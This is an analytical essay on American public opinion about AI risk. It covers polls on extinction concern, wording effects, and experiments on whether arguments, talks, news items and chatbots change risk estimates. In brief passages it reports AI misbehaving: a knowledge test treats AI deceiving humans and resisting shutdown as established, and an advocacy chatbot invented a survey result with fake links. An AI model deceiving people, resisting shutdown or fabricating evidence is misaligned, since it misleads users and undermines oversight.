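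The latest figures on how people view the speed of AI development come from an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In that poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The prominent warnings from AI insiders in the month before the poll probably don't explain the result, because YouGov had already found 65% saying "too quickly" in a poll that ended on June 1, and 71% on a similar question in early May.

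The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, and 68% chose "too little". In the center's previous survey, reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 43% of the people who expected AI to have a very positive impact still thought the government had done too little. As early as April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, estimated that 70% of adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and that 51% would support a pause on some AI research.

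Few people trust companies with AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly. That question covers every business that uses AI, but people are suspicious of the developers too. In a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults in May, large majorities thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and to replace workers. Two-thirds also doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use. Many people therefore want rules that they don't expect to work, and this doubt counts against a ban as well as against standards.

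Several pollsters have repeated their questions since 2023. The last row shows a Fox News question, as RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports it.

| Opinion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
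| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | below 27% | below 27% | 31% | 27% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University) | – | – | 69% | 74% |
| Confident the federal government can regulate AI (RealClearPolling) | 39% | – | – | 36% |

The share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI jumped once, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. It has stayed there since, although AI has become far more capable. Opinion has shifted within age groups, however. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

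Three years of rapid progress in AI did not, by themselves, make the public as a whole more worried. One possible reason is that many people don't realize how much AI has improved. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring to compare AI with professionals at various tasks. Only 26% thought AI was better at scientific research, and 28% expected it to be better in ten years. For creating software, the figures were 34% and 37%. Yet 54% thought AI already was, or was likely to become, more intelligent than people. Some may expect this to take much longer than ten years, and others may not have considered that an AI more intelligent than people would probably be better at these tasks.

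### Why extinction figures vary so much

The best-known extinction question is YouGov's, which asks people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing website. YouGov (2025) reported 37% for March 2025 and 43% for June, and by spring 2026 the figure was 45%. The later polls had about 1,100 respondents each, so the six-point rise between March and June 2025 is barely larger than sampling error. The full rise from 36% to 45% is more convincing, but it only returned concern to about its April 2023 level.

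Other pollsters have asked about this danger differently. Rethink Priorities gave its 2,444 respondents time limits and asked which cause of extinction was most likely. YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of registered voters for The Argument, an online magazine. Bryson Gillette asked whether various risks were good reasons not to build superhuman AI in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the poll that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's statement that year.

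| Question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI? | Bryson Gillette, Sept.–Oct. 2025, 2,000 adults | 66% good reason |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, March–April 2026, 1,099 citizens | 45% very or somewhat |
| How likely is AI to end humanity, with no time limit? | YouGov, April 2023, 1,000 citizens | 44% very or somewhat likely |
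| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | Jain, May–June 2026, 3,008 voters | 27% likely |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023, 2,444 adults | 22% at least moderately likely |
| If anybody builds superintelligence, will everyone on Earth die? | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 22% agree |
| Which causes of extinction are the most likely (up to three)? | YouGov, August 2025, 1,128 citizens | 16% include AI |
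| How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Which single cause of extinction is the most likely? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% choose AI |

Four of these results come from April 2023, and they run from 4% to 44%. Nobody has to be confused or dishonest for this to happen. As a hypothetical example, take 100 adults with these beliefs:

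| Number of people | AI ends humanity within 10 years | Within 50 years | Ever | Nuclear war ever does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 35 | 1% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 45 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 20% |

Suppose everyone in a group says they are concerned about any danger with at least a 10% chance of ever happening, and calls a chance of 25% or more "moderately likely". Then 55% are concerned about extinction from AI, 20% think it moderately likely within 50 years, and 5% think it moderately likely within ten. Also, 5% think AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The group's average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is about 15%. A campaigner could truthfully cite the 55%, and an opponent could cite either 5% figure.

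Choosing from a list shows how people rank the dangers but not how large they think each one is. Someone who gives AI a 40% chance of ending humanity will still leave it out if they give nuclear war 50% and can pick only one. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 42% picked nuclear war. The share who picked AI was 4% in 2023 and 16% in 2025, and much of that difference is probably due to the later poll allowing three choices instead of one.

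The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that people could be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When it separately asked how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI, 72% said only a little or not at all. A question that mixes probability with severity still has some use for predicting support for a ban, since the benchmark multiplies the two, but it can't replace an estimate of how likely extinction is.

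Naming a cause seems to raise concern. Early in its second April 2023 poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. When it later asked about specific causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, although anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about the general case. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a specific event as more likely than a broader one that includes it. The result also fits Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that people judge an unprecedented event by whether they can imagine a way for it to happen.

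Some changes to a poll's design matter less than one might expect. Critics said that earlier questions in YouGov's first 2023 poll had primed people by mentioning "profound risks". YouGov removed those questions from the start of its second poll, asked about eight other causes of extinction alongside AI, and let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible. The result was again 46%.

### How much the answers mean

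The answers a poll offers can produce a majority by themselves. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) offered three degrees of concern ("somewhat", "very" and "extremely") but only one unconcerned answer ("not at all"). In total, 69% chose one of the first three. YouGov's scale has two answers on each side, and 22% of its respondents in 2026 chose "not very concerned", which Verasight didn't offer. Some of them would presumably have picked "somewhat concerned" on Verasight's scale. Verasight also asked about domination by AI, which is a milder fate than extinction, so the scale doesn't explain the whole difference between the polls.

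Agree-or-disagree questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement the pollster presents. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults about two opposite statements. They found that 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. If answers were perfectly consistent, the share who disagreed with "better" would also be 35%, but it was only 26%. Similarly, the share who agreed with "better" was about 11 points higher than the share who disagreed with "worse". Acquiescence could therefore be adding roughly ten points to agreement with each statement, although some people may sincerely expect AI to improve life in some ways and worsen it in others.

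This suggests that 22%, the share who agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone, is if anything too high. But the statement presents that outcome as certain, so someone who put the chance at 30% should disagree with it, yet might still have good reason to want a ban.

Many of these polls, including all of YouGov's, use opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. Pollsters weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age, education and past vote, but weighting can't correct for careless answers. The recruitment method seems to matter little for general attitudes. Annenberg and Quinnipiac, which recruit at random, found 68% and 74% dissatisfied with the amount of regulation, and 75% wanted more in YouGov's opt-in poll.

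Careless or joking answers matter more when an opinion is rare, because an error of three points could account for much of a 4% result but would hardly affect a 45% one. In August 2025, 3% of YouGov's respondents, and 6% of those under 30, chose a zombie apocalypse as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. In April 2023, 25% called an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Many respondents apparently use "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible", so the 44% who said at least that much about AI may include many who think it only possible that AI will wipe out humanity.

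Other signs suggest that people don't fully hold the beliefs they report. In the same poll, 18% of adults thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause. If they firmly believed this, many would have little reason to save for retirement. Rethink Priorities warns that questions like its own may elicit "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because someone asked. In The Argument's poll, nearly all the voters who thought extinction from AI was likely left AI off their list of top issues.

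People also see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 49% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% considered it that risky for them personally. If people were mainly thinking of extinction, the two figures should be close, because extinction would kill them too.

*Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes how 403 Americans rated 16 possible concerns about AI in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and superintelligence was in the lower group. People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the rest (the average correlation was 0.48), and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A person's answer about extinction may therefore largely reflect a general mood about AI, as answers on Bullock and colleagues'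 risk scale seemed to.

That mood is real, however. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Their answers about AI's expected impact on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two interviews, almost the same as the 0.66 for how often they used AI. People who were inventing an opinion each time would not be so consistent. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and opinions on that could be much less stable. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 18% answered "not sure", the same share as were very concerned.

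Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their fears to avoid looking foolish. It asked them to guess what share of the population would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said so themselves. The small gap could mean that a few people were embarrassed to admit their fear or that people slightly overestimate others' fear, but it gives no sign that a large group is hiding it.

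### Whether knowing or using AI changes minds

People who say they know a lot about AI tend to be more worried about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of those who felt they knew "a great deal" were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew "hardly anything". The more knowledgeable group, by their own rating, were also more likely to be very excited (12% against 3%), so they may feel more strongly both ways. Travis M. found no relationship between self-rated knowledge and concern, but only 11 of the 403 participants called themselves experts or entirely ignorant.

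People's claims to understand AI are a poor guide to what they know about it. In July 2026, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* tested whether 5,154 adults could tell if 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of all adults. The daily users averaged 49% correct and the full sample 48%, about what guessing would produce.

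People who did better on a test of AI knowledge were more likely to say that extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette asked people about 16 abilities, some of which AI already has, and grouped them by score. The share who agreed was 79% among high scorers, 65% in the middle group and 48% among low scorers. But 46% of those who said their own knowledge was advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers.

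The test has a built-in bias, which makes it harder to conclude from this result that informing people would frighten them. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to get those right, even if they know nothing else about it. Low scorers were also less enthusiastic about the benefits, so they may have paid less attention. But for superhuman AI, the difference between high and low scorers averaged about 25 points on the risks and only 8 on the benefits, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

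People who use AI tend to have a better opinion of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. Familiar, helpful products may make AI seem safer, but people who like AI are also more inclined to use it. The two groups differed less on regulation, with 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users saying the government had done too little.

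The pattern was reversed for concern about extinction, at least in April 2023. YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users may take AI's power more seriously while still enjoying its benefits. They were probably also younger, and younger adults were more concerned. None of these surveys randomly assigned people to learn about AI or use it, so they can't show whether doing either would change anyone's mind.

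Demographic traits explain very little of the variation in people's concern about AI. In the Clearer Thinking study, age, gender, education, politics, income, religiosity and several other traits together accounted for 8% of it. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more worried. Eom and colleagues found that people with and without college degrees had almost identical views of AI's risk to society, and that views differed only slightly between parties.

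Age is the main exception, but the age gap may have little to do with AI. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. The age gaps for asteroids, climate change and alien invasions were about as large.

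## How far arguments alone move people

Researchers and campaigners have run a handful of mostly small tests of whether arguments make people more worried about AI. In the tests that asked people to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out or disempower humanity, the average estimate rose by 1 to 11 percentage points shortly after they heard the arguments. None of these tests had a proper control group, so something other than the arguments may have caused some of the rise.

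### Eleven short arguments

A 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, comes closest to testing theoretical argument in isolation. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave their estimate again.

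In the largest poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 points from 24%. (The median was only 11%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up.) About 175 people changed their answers. If each of them had been as likely to go down as up, a gap at least this large between the two groups would occur about one time in fifteen, so the poll is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect.

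Much of the change in people's estimates was probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number or picked a range, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in the same place. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

One of the eleven texts was a control. The survey introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, yet it came third from last at raising estimates, which is the more important measure. The ratings seem close to useless as a guide to whether an argument persuaded anyone, although only about 45 people read each text, which is too few to rank the texts reliably.

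The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It told people that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. One reader of the results suggested that people who had already given a higher number may have lowered it toward the experts' figure, which would be a sensible response to the evidence.

In some of the smaller polls, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average. The sample is tiny, but chance would produce such a lopsided split only about one time in eighty. AI Impacts changed the format between polls instead of assigning it at random, so something else may have differed too.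 Still, this may be the most important result in the survey, because outside a study, organized opponents will make sure people hear counterarguments.

### A book talk at Harvard

The 1.3-point rise came from a paragraph or so of text. The Harvard event in March 2026 presented the argument at much greater length. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The host, Greg Kestin, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

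About 180 people came to the event, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after. The survey asked for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which is close to the *p* of the threshold model. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer afterward, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. Respondents chose from seven broad ranges, which Kestin and Soares converted to midpoints, so moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counted as 20 points even if the person had only gone from 59% to 61%.

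The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, raising their estimates by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. The average rose by 10 points among people with moderate familiarity and by 3 among those with a great deal. It fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts, but only because two of them lowered their answers. All the groups started from similar estimates, so prior belief doesn't explain the pattern. People who already knew the argument probably had less to learn from hearing it again. However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone whose mind had just changed might conclude that they hadn't known much before.

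There are several reasons to discount the average rise. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual, and 93% of these attendees already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. The study had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk about something else, so nobody knows how many people would have raised their answers just from thinking about the question for an hour. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though the anonymous survey should have reduced it. Soares himself co-wrote the study.

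Self-selection doesn't clearly exaggerate the effect, though. Of the 89 respondents, 73 had already heard or read at least a moderate amount about these arguments, and most of the public has probably heard much less. People sampled at random might have changed their views more than this audience did, had they attended.

### News stories, headlines and a reading test

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of existential risks, ran a larger test in December 2022. It showed each of 500 American and Dutch adults one of ten articles or videos about AI risk, with 50 people assigned to each item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants also named AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before. This figure partly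 reflects memory, since they had just read or watched something about AI risk.

Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes a second round in April 2023, which tested seven items on 350 Americans. The average estimate rose by 11 points among people who read an article in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky, by about 9 for interviews on CNN and CNBC, and by about 4 for the two weakest items. The median barely moved for several items, so much of the rise in their averages came from a few people whose estimates jumped sharply. Items from outlets that participants trusted tended to raise estimates more, with some exceptions.

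In the same round, respondents also said whether they would support a government moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 if the labs did not quickly pause by themselves. The share who said yes rose from 22% to 35% on average, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*. This is one of the few tests to measure anything like support for a ban, and 13 points is a big increase. But the policy was a pause, and several of the items openly called for one, so people may have been repeating a recommendation they had just read.

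In all these tests, the same people answered the same question immediately before and after an item about AI risk, and there was no control group. Most participants could probably guess which answer the researchers hoped for. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and one critic pointed out that its American users are unusually liberal and well educated. Some items also relied on the authority of scientists such as Stuart Russell, so the results combine the effects of argument and expert testimony.

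*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used a better design. Three experiments in 2024 randomly assigned a total of 10,800 American and British participants to see five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic AI risk, headlines about other aspects of AI, or no headlines. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines about catastrophic risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another, or 6 to 7% of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3%, and could be due to chance.

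A headline contains less than an argument does, so these results may understate the effect of an argument. But they are the best evidence that messages about extinction have some effect, because the groups differed only in what they had seen. They also suggest that the effect is small.

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* is the weakest test and has the most positive result. In it, 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk, which took about three minutes. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risk and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 65% of people didn't change their estimate.

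The texts were probably not that much better at raising concern. Wilson didn't measure anyone's concern before the reading, but asked people afterward how it had affected them. They could choose from three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned". Twenty of the hundred participants were Wilson's friends and family. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest of the four texts, but the differences between them were small enough that they could be due to chance.

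### Chatbots that argue the case

Unlike a text, a chatbot can respond to a reader's particular doubts. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) introduced a bot for this purpose. Users type their reasons for thinking AI won't kill everyone, and the bot tries to supply whatever they are missing. It asks for their age and profession to tailor its answers. AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, has a similar bot that links to its sources and relies more on answers written by people.

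Very little is known about whether these bots work. Samin's bot asks users how helpful a reply was, on a scale from "Not at all" (0) to "Completely changed my mind" (10). When Samin published the results, 24 people had answered, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. People who rate a reply are probably not typical of those who read one, and at least one person answered 0 because they already agreed. The question also mixes helpfulness with persuasion. In the discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, someone who had worked on the Existential Risk Observatory's tests suggested giving the bot to 300 paid participants and asking them about extinction before and after. To be a real experiment, this would also need a control group who chatted with the bot about something else.

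Some users also complained that the answers were too long, and one became wary because the site was so plainly trying to convince them. Another caught the bot inventing a survey result and the links to support it. Samin replied that most conversations are about the arguments and rarely depend on such figures.

### What the shifts are worth as evidence

An average shift implies a rough likelihood ratio. In the AI Impacts survey, the average rose from 24% to 25.3%. That raises the odds from 0.316 (24 to 76) to 0.339 (25.3 to 74.7), which is a likelihood ratio of 1.07. A perfectly Bayesian reader whose estimates matched these averages would therefore have thought they were only 7% more likely to come across an argument that good if AI is dangerous than if it isn't.

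In the threshold model's worked example, a person who started at 20% needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 before preferring a ban to mandatory standards. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so reaching 4 would take about twenty pieces with a ratio of 1.07 each.

| Test | Average estimate | Rough likelihood ratio | Messages needed to reach 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short argument (AI Impacts) | 24% to 25.3% | 1.07 | About 20 |
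| Harvard event, everyone | 50.5% to 56.9% | 1.3 | 5 or 6 |
| Harvard event, newcomers (assuming they began near 50%) | 50% to 62% | 1.6 | About 3 |
| One article or video (Existential Risk Observatory, 2022) | 13.5% to 20.3% | 1.6 | About 3 |

Kestin and Soares also report "likelihood ratios", including one of 3,734 to 1. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up. That result is 3,734 times more probable if each of them had a 29-in-35 chance of going up than if the chance was one in two. For the newcomers, the ratio is 512 to 1, because all nine who changed their answers went up, and nine fair coins all land heads one time in 512. These test statistics are good evidence that the audience's answers shifted upward, but they don't measure how far the answers shifted or how strong the arguments were.

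The figure of twenty messages is only a rough estimate, mainly because arguments about AI risk are not independent. Most share a few premises, and someone who has rejected a premise once will probably reject it again. At Harvard, people who already knew the subject well changed their views a quarter as much as newcomers did, which suggests that later messages persuade much less than the first. If so, the true number could be far above twenty, or no number might be enough.

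The averages also don't show how many people moved or how far. A rise of 1.3 points could come from a hundred people each going up by 1.3, which would change hardly anyone's view of a ban, or from two people going up by 65, and possibly becoming supporters, while the other 98 ignored the argument. The truth is probably nearer the second case, because most people in the survey didn't move at all. None of these tests measured how many people crossed the point at which they prefer a ban, which would be more useful for campaigners to know.

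The ratio needed to reach 50% also depends on where a person starts. It is only 1.2 for someone at 45% but 49 for someone at 2%. The conversion assumes that the argument caused the whole change in people's answers. If half of the Harvard shift came from politeness or from being asked twice, the ratio would be about 1.14, and it would take ten or eleven such evenings to reach a ratio of 4.

### How this compares with persuasion in general

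Small effects are normal in persuasion research. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) used a series of randomized experiments to show that nearly everyone moves at least a little in the direction of the information they are given, and that people of different political views move by about the same amount. Information rarely, if ever, backfires by pushing people who dislike it the other way. For example, evidence that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate would make both supporters and opponents like the policy more, but they would still disagree (quoted in *Don't argue, just talk data*, Yale Alumni Magazine).

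If that holds for AI, campaigners needn't worry much that warnings will make skeptics more skeptical, but they shouldn't expect one message to win most of them over. The 15% who lowered their estimates in the AI Impacts survey are not a counterexample, because people who can't remember where they put a slider will set it lower about as often as higher.

A cleverer message may not help much. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck report 59 randomized experiments on political ads in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. The effects were small regardless of the message, who sent it or who saw it, although researchers had often supposed that small averages hid large effects for the right ad or viewer.

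Political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that campaign contact in general elections often has almost no effect, especially near election day. In a thread about *When and why are campaigns' persuasive effects small*, Broockman gives two possible explanations. Voters may be too partisan to listen, or they may be reasoning like Bayesians who already know so much about the candidates that new information changes their views little. The second explanation is more encouraging for people who want to talk about AI, because most of the public has heard few arguments about superintelligence and has not yet taken sides.

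Experiments on unfamiliar policies find larger effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message in favor of a little-discussed policy, such as research into geoengineering. Support rose by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between people who thought an AI had written the message and those who thought a human expert had. The researchers deliberately chose topics on which people had weak opinions. But *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written messages also shifted attitudes on polarized questions, such as an assault weapons ban.

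Conversations with AI have produced some of the largest effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Talking to a model for about nine minutes was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message. The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

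Skilled humans are less persuasive than AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. In text chats, they shifted people's views by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people. AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, making about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

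*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. The tailoring result fits the British experiments, and it gives Samin little reason to expect much from matching messages to users' ages and professions. The British experiments did find that conversation helps, though, and they are so large that this result is hard to dismiss.

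These findings should make campaigners hopeful about chatbots, but they don't transfer directly to superintelligence. A bot arguing about taxes or student athletes has plenty of facts to cite. The theoretical case for AI risk concerns a system nobody has built and rests more on inferences than on facts, so a bot making that case may lack the facts that persuade people most. It could cite laboratory results and real incidents, but then it wouldn't be using argument alone. A bot may also be less persuasive if users think it has an agenda. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect when ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions.

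The larger problem is getting people to have a conversation about the issue at all. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot subtly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used a normal version of the chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the stealth approach had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21.

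The quiet version failed mostly because basic income seldom came up. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added economic news and suggested topics to the site, yet 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of one dedicated conversation. Campaigners can argue openly, but they still need people's attention, and they can't pay the whole electorate to listen. The researchers who tested AI-risk arguments all paid or otherwise secured an audience first, so a campaign should expect a smaller effect per person than they measured.

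Changing people's beliefs is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a petition, but that its effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated. The argument that most raises people's estimates of extinction risk may therefore not be the one that gets the most people to call Congress.

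### Which effects last

None of the tests of AI-risk arguments included a follow-up survey, so it is unknown how long the arguments' effects last. Studies of other subjects provide the only guide.

| Message | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation on British politics (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | – | After one month | 36–42% |
| AI conversation on British politics (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after a median of ten months | 14% |
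| Conversation with a human persuader (same study) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero | 5% |
| AI conversation in favor of social media (Velez and colleagues) | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks | 60% |

The same 2026 study also measured action. People who had talked to an AI about Save the Children gave it about 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus than people who had talked about something else. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

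Because people forget, the effects of the twenty messages don't simply add up. Suppose a campaign reaches the same person with one argument a month, and 40% of each argument's effect survives from one month to the next. The total effect would never exceed that of about 1.7 arguments, however long the campaign ran, because each new argument would eventually only replace what the person had lost. Keeping the total at twenty arguments' worth would take about twelve arguments a month.

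That is probably too pessimistic, because the loss seems to slow down. If people lost 60% of the effect every month, only one part in ten thousand would remain after ten months, but the 2026 study found that 14% remained. Some of what people learn apparently stays with them. If 14% of every effect were permanent, it would take about 140 short arguments to produce a lasting change equal to the initial effect of twenty. This estimate uses a figure from long conversations about British policy and still assumes that the arguments are independent, so it shows little more than that the task is large. The assumption that repeated messages add up also needs care. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one that scholars and pundits have generally accepted about partisan media.

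Public opinion can change a lot even when single messages have small effects. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) lists conditions under which both would be true. Some influences may last for decades, as those of childhood do. People may absorb views from society through many weak ties, and from the attitudes implicit in what they read and watch. They may also respond to the average of what they hear rather than the total. In that case, adding one argument to a lifetime of messages will have a barely measurable effect in an experiment, while a shift in what everybody around them is saying could change their minds.

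Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports four surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, each of about 300 Americans, that asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI without being prompted rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto calls the method rough and puts little weight on the exact figures, but the increase is too large to be sampling error. Arguments may have contributed to it, but they can't be given all the credit, since over the same years people also started using chatbots, read about AI accidents and heard prominent scientists say they were afraid.

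## How far warnings from experts and industry insiders move people

In September 2026, several people who build AI for a living warned Americans that it might kill everyone, and most Americans followed the news. The share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% to 39% in the closest thing to a clean before-and-after comparison, a change that could be chance. Warnings may raise people's fear of extinction by more than that, but the polls can't show whether they do. AI experts are also harder to defer to than most experts.

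### When deferring makes sense

Trusting a doctor's diagnosis of a tumor is usually reasonable. The doctor has seen many tumors and learned from past mistakes, and most other doctors would give the same diagnosis. The patient can know all this without understanding oncology.

Much of what usually makes experts credible is missing for superintelligence. Nobody has seen one, so nobody has a record of correct predictions about it, and skill at building today's models is only partly relevant. AI researchers also disagree widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave less. Lay people can still learn something from such estimates, even though trusting experts doesn't tell them which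 one to believe. If a patient's doctors put the chance that an operation will be fatal at anything from 1% to 30%, the patient at least knows that the operation isn't routine.

Quoting a typical expert estimate of the risk of extinction from AI can backfire, because more than half the public already thinks the risk is higher. The median answer in the researchers' survey was about 5%. Rethink Priorities found that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI before 2100 at around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

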